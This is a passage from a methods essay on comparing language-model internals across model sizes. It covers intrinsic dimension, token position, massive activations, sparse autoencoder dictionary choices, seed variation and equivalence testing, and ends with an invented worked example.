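Researchers can build a cloud of points from all the tokens of one prompt or from the last tokens of many prompts. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) showed that shuffling tokens raises the intrinsic dimension of the first kind of cloud and lowers that of the second. They used 2,244 texts from the Pile, each cut to 1,024 tokens. For the first kind, they shuffled the tokens within each prompt. For the second, they shuffled a 20-token stretch from each text and recorded only the last token. Lee and colleagues also found that shuffling lowered the dimension across texts.

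Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that tokens in a coherent prompt have low dimension because they share meaning, and that shuffling raises the dimension by destroying that shared meaning. Their explanation for last tokens is less convincing because it uses the same loss of shared meaning to explain a fall in dimension. A researcher who measured the tokens within a prompt for a small model and last tokens for a large one could wrongly conclude that the effect of word order reverses with model size.

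### Text length and token position

Longer texts change activations because each token's state depends on all the earlier tokens. They also change gradients. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 1/128 over 128 tokens and 1/512 over 512 tokens. With 512 tokens, changing what one early token contributes moves the head's output only a quarter as much, so the gradient for that contribution is also about a quarter as large. Averaging attribution over tokens then lowers the score fourfold, while adding it up roughly cancels the drop because there are four times as many tokens. Real heads often focus on a few tokens, so researchers need to measure the size of the effect.

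*The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (2022) measured such gradients in a model that reads long documents in segments, scoring each token by how strongly the loss depended on its starting vector. With segments of 128 tokens, the last segment accounted for 53.4% of the total score and the first for less than 0.01%. Adding more early text to such a document would therefore lower the average score per token considerably but hardly change the total.

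Context length also affects dimension. *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024) treated each of 80 books as a sequence of a model's next-word predictions and varied how many earlier words the model could see. The dimension of this sequence was about 4.0 with one word of context, about 6.5 once the context exceeded 16 words, and 6.39 with 512 words. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the dimension settled at a similar value in three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different families. Both papers measured the dimension of predictions, so the dimension of hidden states may respond differently to context length.

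SAEs also reconstruct later tokens less accurately, as Gao and colleagues reported. Lieberum and colleagues found that most of the rise in error in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B came within the first few tokens, so an SAE would look more accurate on ten-token prompts than on long documents.

Some measurements are less sensitive. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M to learn how long each latent's activity tends to persist from token to token. When the training texts grew from 32 to 512 tokens, the median persistence rose from 0.122 to 0.151. This 24% rise is small compared with the differences between latents, but it is large enough to matter when trying to show that two model sizes agree to within 10%.

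The first token needs separate treatment because it often has a few extremely large coordinates (massive activations). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 97% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When they left out the first token, that direction's share fell to 3%. With a share of 97%, the participation ratio is at most 1.06. Without the first token, it is at least 33 if no other direction holds more than 3%. So two researchers using the same model and texts could get ratios that differ thirtyfold if one includes the first token and the other leaves it out.

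Leaving out the first token in every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance after the first token was left out. Researchers should therefore check the dominant direction's share of the variance separately for each model size.

### Other conditions to match

Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, but models from different releases may not. The same number of tokens can then cover different amounts of text, and the last token may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only texts with at least 1,024 tokens under every model's tokenizer and used the first 1,024, so the passages may have differed in length between models. Cutting every text after the same word would have kept the passages identical, but the number of tokens could then have differed.

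The number of texts needed depends on the model's width. With 2,000 hidden states, a PCA count could not exceed 1,999 for Pythia-12B, whose width is 5,120, but could reach the full width of 1,024 for Pythia-410M. The count might therefore appear to stop growing with width only because there were too few texts. The sample should be several times larger than the largest width, and halving it should hardly change the result. For nearest-neighbour estimators, halving the sample also halves the number of passages per word, so a change may come from the vocabulary switch.

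Pairing layers by relative depth is less reliable near the output, as the word clusters in Qwen3 showed. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction accounted for much less variance at the final layer than in the middle. Measuring every layer in both models avoids choosing one pair in advance.

If each model generates its own answers, any differences in length or vocabulary can also change the measurements. A researcher can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model processing it by running both models on the small model's answers and then on the large model's. If the results depend on which model generated the text but not on which model processes it, size has affected the generated text rather than how the models represent a given text.

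Finally, both models should be able to do the task, as the comparisons of circuits and input attributions showed. Even for ordinary text, Viswanathan and colleagues found that prompts whose tokens a model predicted poorly tended to have a higher dimension. Larger models predict text better, so a lower dimension in a large model might reflect its better predictions. As with the factual questions in Pythia, the researcher can report results for all items and, separately, for those both models get right.

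### Choices that have no neutral answer

SAEs for two models of different widths can have the same number of latents or the same ratio of latents to model width, but not both. Delisle and Tan kept the ratio the same, at four latents per coordinate, while Sarkar and Deka kept the number the same, at 16,384 latents for both sizes of Gemma 2. The 9B model's SAE would need about 25,500 latents to match the 2B model's ratio.

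The choice of dictionary sizes can influence the answer. Equal dictionaries cap both models at the same number of features, which favours finding equal counts. Dictionaries proportional to width let the count grow with width, which favours finding equal proportions. The fairest solution is to run both comparisons and check whether the conclusion holds in each. The dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released double in size at each step, so none matches the width ratio exactly. A researcher could compare the 2B model's 16,384-latent dictionary with the 9B model's dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, which are below and above the proportional size.

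Researchers could instead match how well the SAEs reconstruct the hidden states, but massive activations complicate this as well. The dominant direction held 78% of the variance in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B, and Delisle and Tan found that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If both SAEs miss 20% of the remaining variance, the total unexplained variance is 4.4% in the 2B and 6.0% in the 9B. The larger model's SAE then looks more than a third worse, although both reconstruct the variance outside the dominant direction equally well. Reporting the error as a share of the variance outside that direction removes this difference.

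The same problem affects L0 and thresholds. L0 can be matched as a number of active features or as a share of the dictionary, and thresholds can be matched as scores or as percentiles. When two conventions lead to different conclusions, the researcher has to say which kind of invariance each one tests.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Even when everything that can be matched has been matched, finding no statistically significant difference between two sizes doesn't show that the models are the same, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) summarises this as "Detection is not certification". Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make an effect statistically significant even if it was far too small to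 matter.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between models is small enough to ignore. Before measuring, the researcher chooses a margin, δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The researcher then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference of δ or more and one to rule out a difference of −δ or less.

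The margin has to be fixed in advance because the result can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the losses of differently designed models and found 5 of 10 pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all 10 at 0.03. Ideally, the margin comes from something measured separately. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe in ten models and set its margin at twice the tolerance it used for differences among the top three layers. In comparisons of model sizes, the margin should also be small enough to exclude the rival hypothesis. In the earlier example, the two hypotheses predict 300 and 467 for Gemma-2-9B, a difference of 167, so a margin of 170 would be too wide to tell them apart.

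### Training seeds as the yardstick

A claim that model size does not matter is about models trained in a certain way, so each training run counts as one observation, however many texts the researcher uses. A run's random seed sets its starting weights and often the order of its data. In simulations where seeds strongly affected results, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that 95% intervals based on test items alone contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding test items makes such intervals narrower but does not reduce the variation between seeds.

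In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two models with the same design but different seeds differed in loss by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021. If one had been larger, a researcher might have attributed this statistically significant difference to size.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best public resource for measuring this variation in language models. It is a set of extra Pythia runs, with ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs of a given size performed similarly, but two of the ten at 410M had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Even ordinary runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, so when models of two sizes answer individual items differently, they may differ no more than two seeds of the same size would.

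Larger families usually have only one public run per size. A researcher can still test whether two particular models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, give equivalent results over a population of texts, but this is a narrower claim than that size makes no difference. Seed variation in the small Pythia models gives a rough idea of what to expect, but van der Wal and colleagues did not train any above 410M, so their runs don't show whether the variation shrinks or grows in larger models.

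An SAE's own seed also affects the results, as the pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 showed. When Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model, only 44% to 68% of latents had a close match in another SAE. Among the 50 latents with the largest effect on the output, the share with a close match was about 10% in two larger Pythia models but 80% to 90% in Gemma 2. So if two sizes of Pythia have few important latents in common, two SAEs trained on a single size might have just as few in common.

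Knopov and Shvai also work out how many runs an equivalence test needs. If the two groups are truly equal and the standard deviation between seeds is s, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes roughly

n = 17(s/δ)²

runs per group, and they recommend at least five. When s is half the margin, five runs are about enough, but when s equals the margin, it takes at least 17. In their main example, with s at 0.8 times the margin, two runs per group would show equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the groups were identical.

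A test of invariance should also include at least three sizes. With only two, a researcher can't tell a measurement that has levelled off from one that rises slowly at every step.

### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether the intrinsic dimension is the same in an invented family with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The researcher uses the same texts, text length, token position and relative depth for every model. In a pilot study, the two most similar kinds of text differed in dimension by 3. The researcher therefore sets the margin at 1.5, so that an acceptable size effect is at most half as large as the smallest text effect. The pilot also suggests a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.55, so the formula asks for only two or three runs and the researcher trains the recommended minimum of five:

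| Width | Dimension in each of five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.1, 21.0, 19.6, 20.7, 20.1 | 20.3 | 0.305 |
| 1,024 | 21.0, 20.3, 21.6, 20.7, 21.4 | 21.0 | 0.275 |
| 2,048 | 21.3, 22.4, 21.0, 22.1, 21.7 | 21.7 | 0.325 |

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances, each divided by its number of runs. For the narrowest and widest models, this is

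√(0.305/5 + 0.325/5) ≈ 0.355.

With five runs per size, the 90% interval extends about 1.86 standard errors on either side of the difference. This factor comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. The widest models have a mean 1.4 higher than the narrowest, so the interval is 1.4 ± 0.66. The same calculation gives the other two intervals:

| Widths compared | Difference | 90% interval | Within ±1.5? |
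|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 1,024 | 0.7 | 0.07 to 1.33 | yes |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 0.7 | 0.06 to 1.34 | yes |
| 512 and 2,048 | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.06 | no |

A conventional test at the 5% level finds no significant difference in dimension between widths 512 and 1,024 or between 1,024 and 2,048. A researcher who measured only two neighbouring sizes could have reported that the dimension is invariant, and the equivalence test would have supported that conclusion. Across all three sizes, however, the dimension rises slightly but steadily, and the total rise over the fourfold increase in width may exceed the equivalence margin.

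The researcher can therefore claim that the dimension is the same to within 1.5 for each doubling of width, but not across the whole family. The results rule out equal proportion, which would have raised the dimension from 20.3 to about 81. All three comparisons would have passed with a margin of 2.5, but it is too late to choose that margin. Training more models would not help much either, because if the true difference is 1.4, it would take about 170 runs of each size to bring the upper end of the interval down to 1.5.
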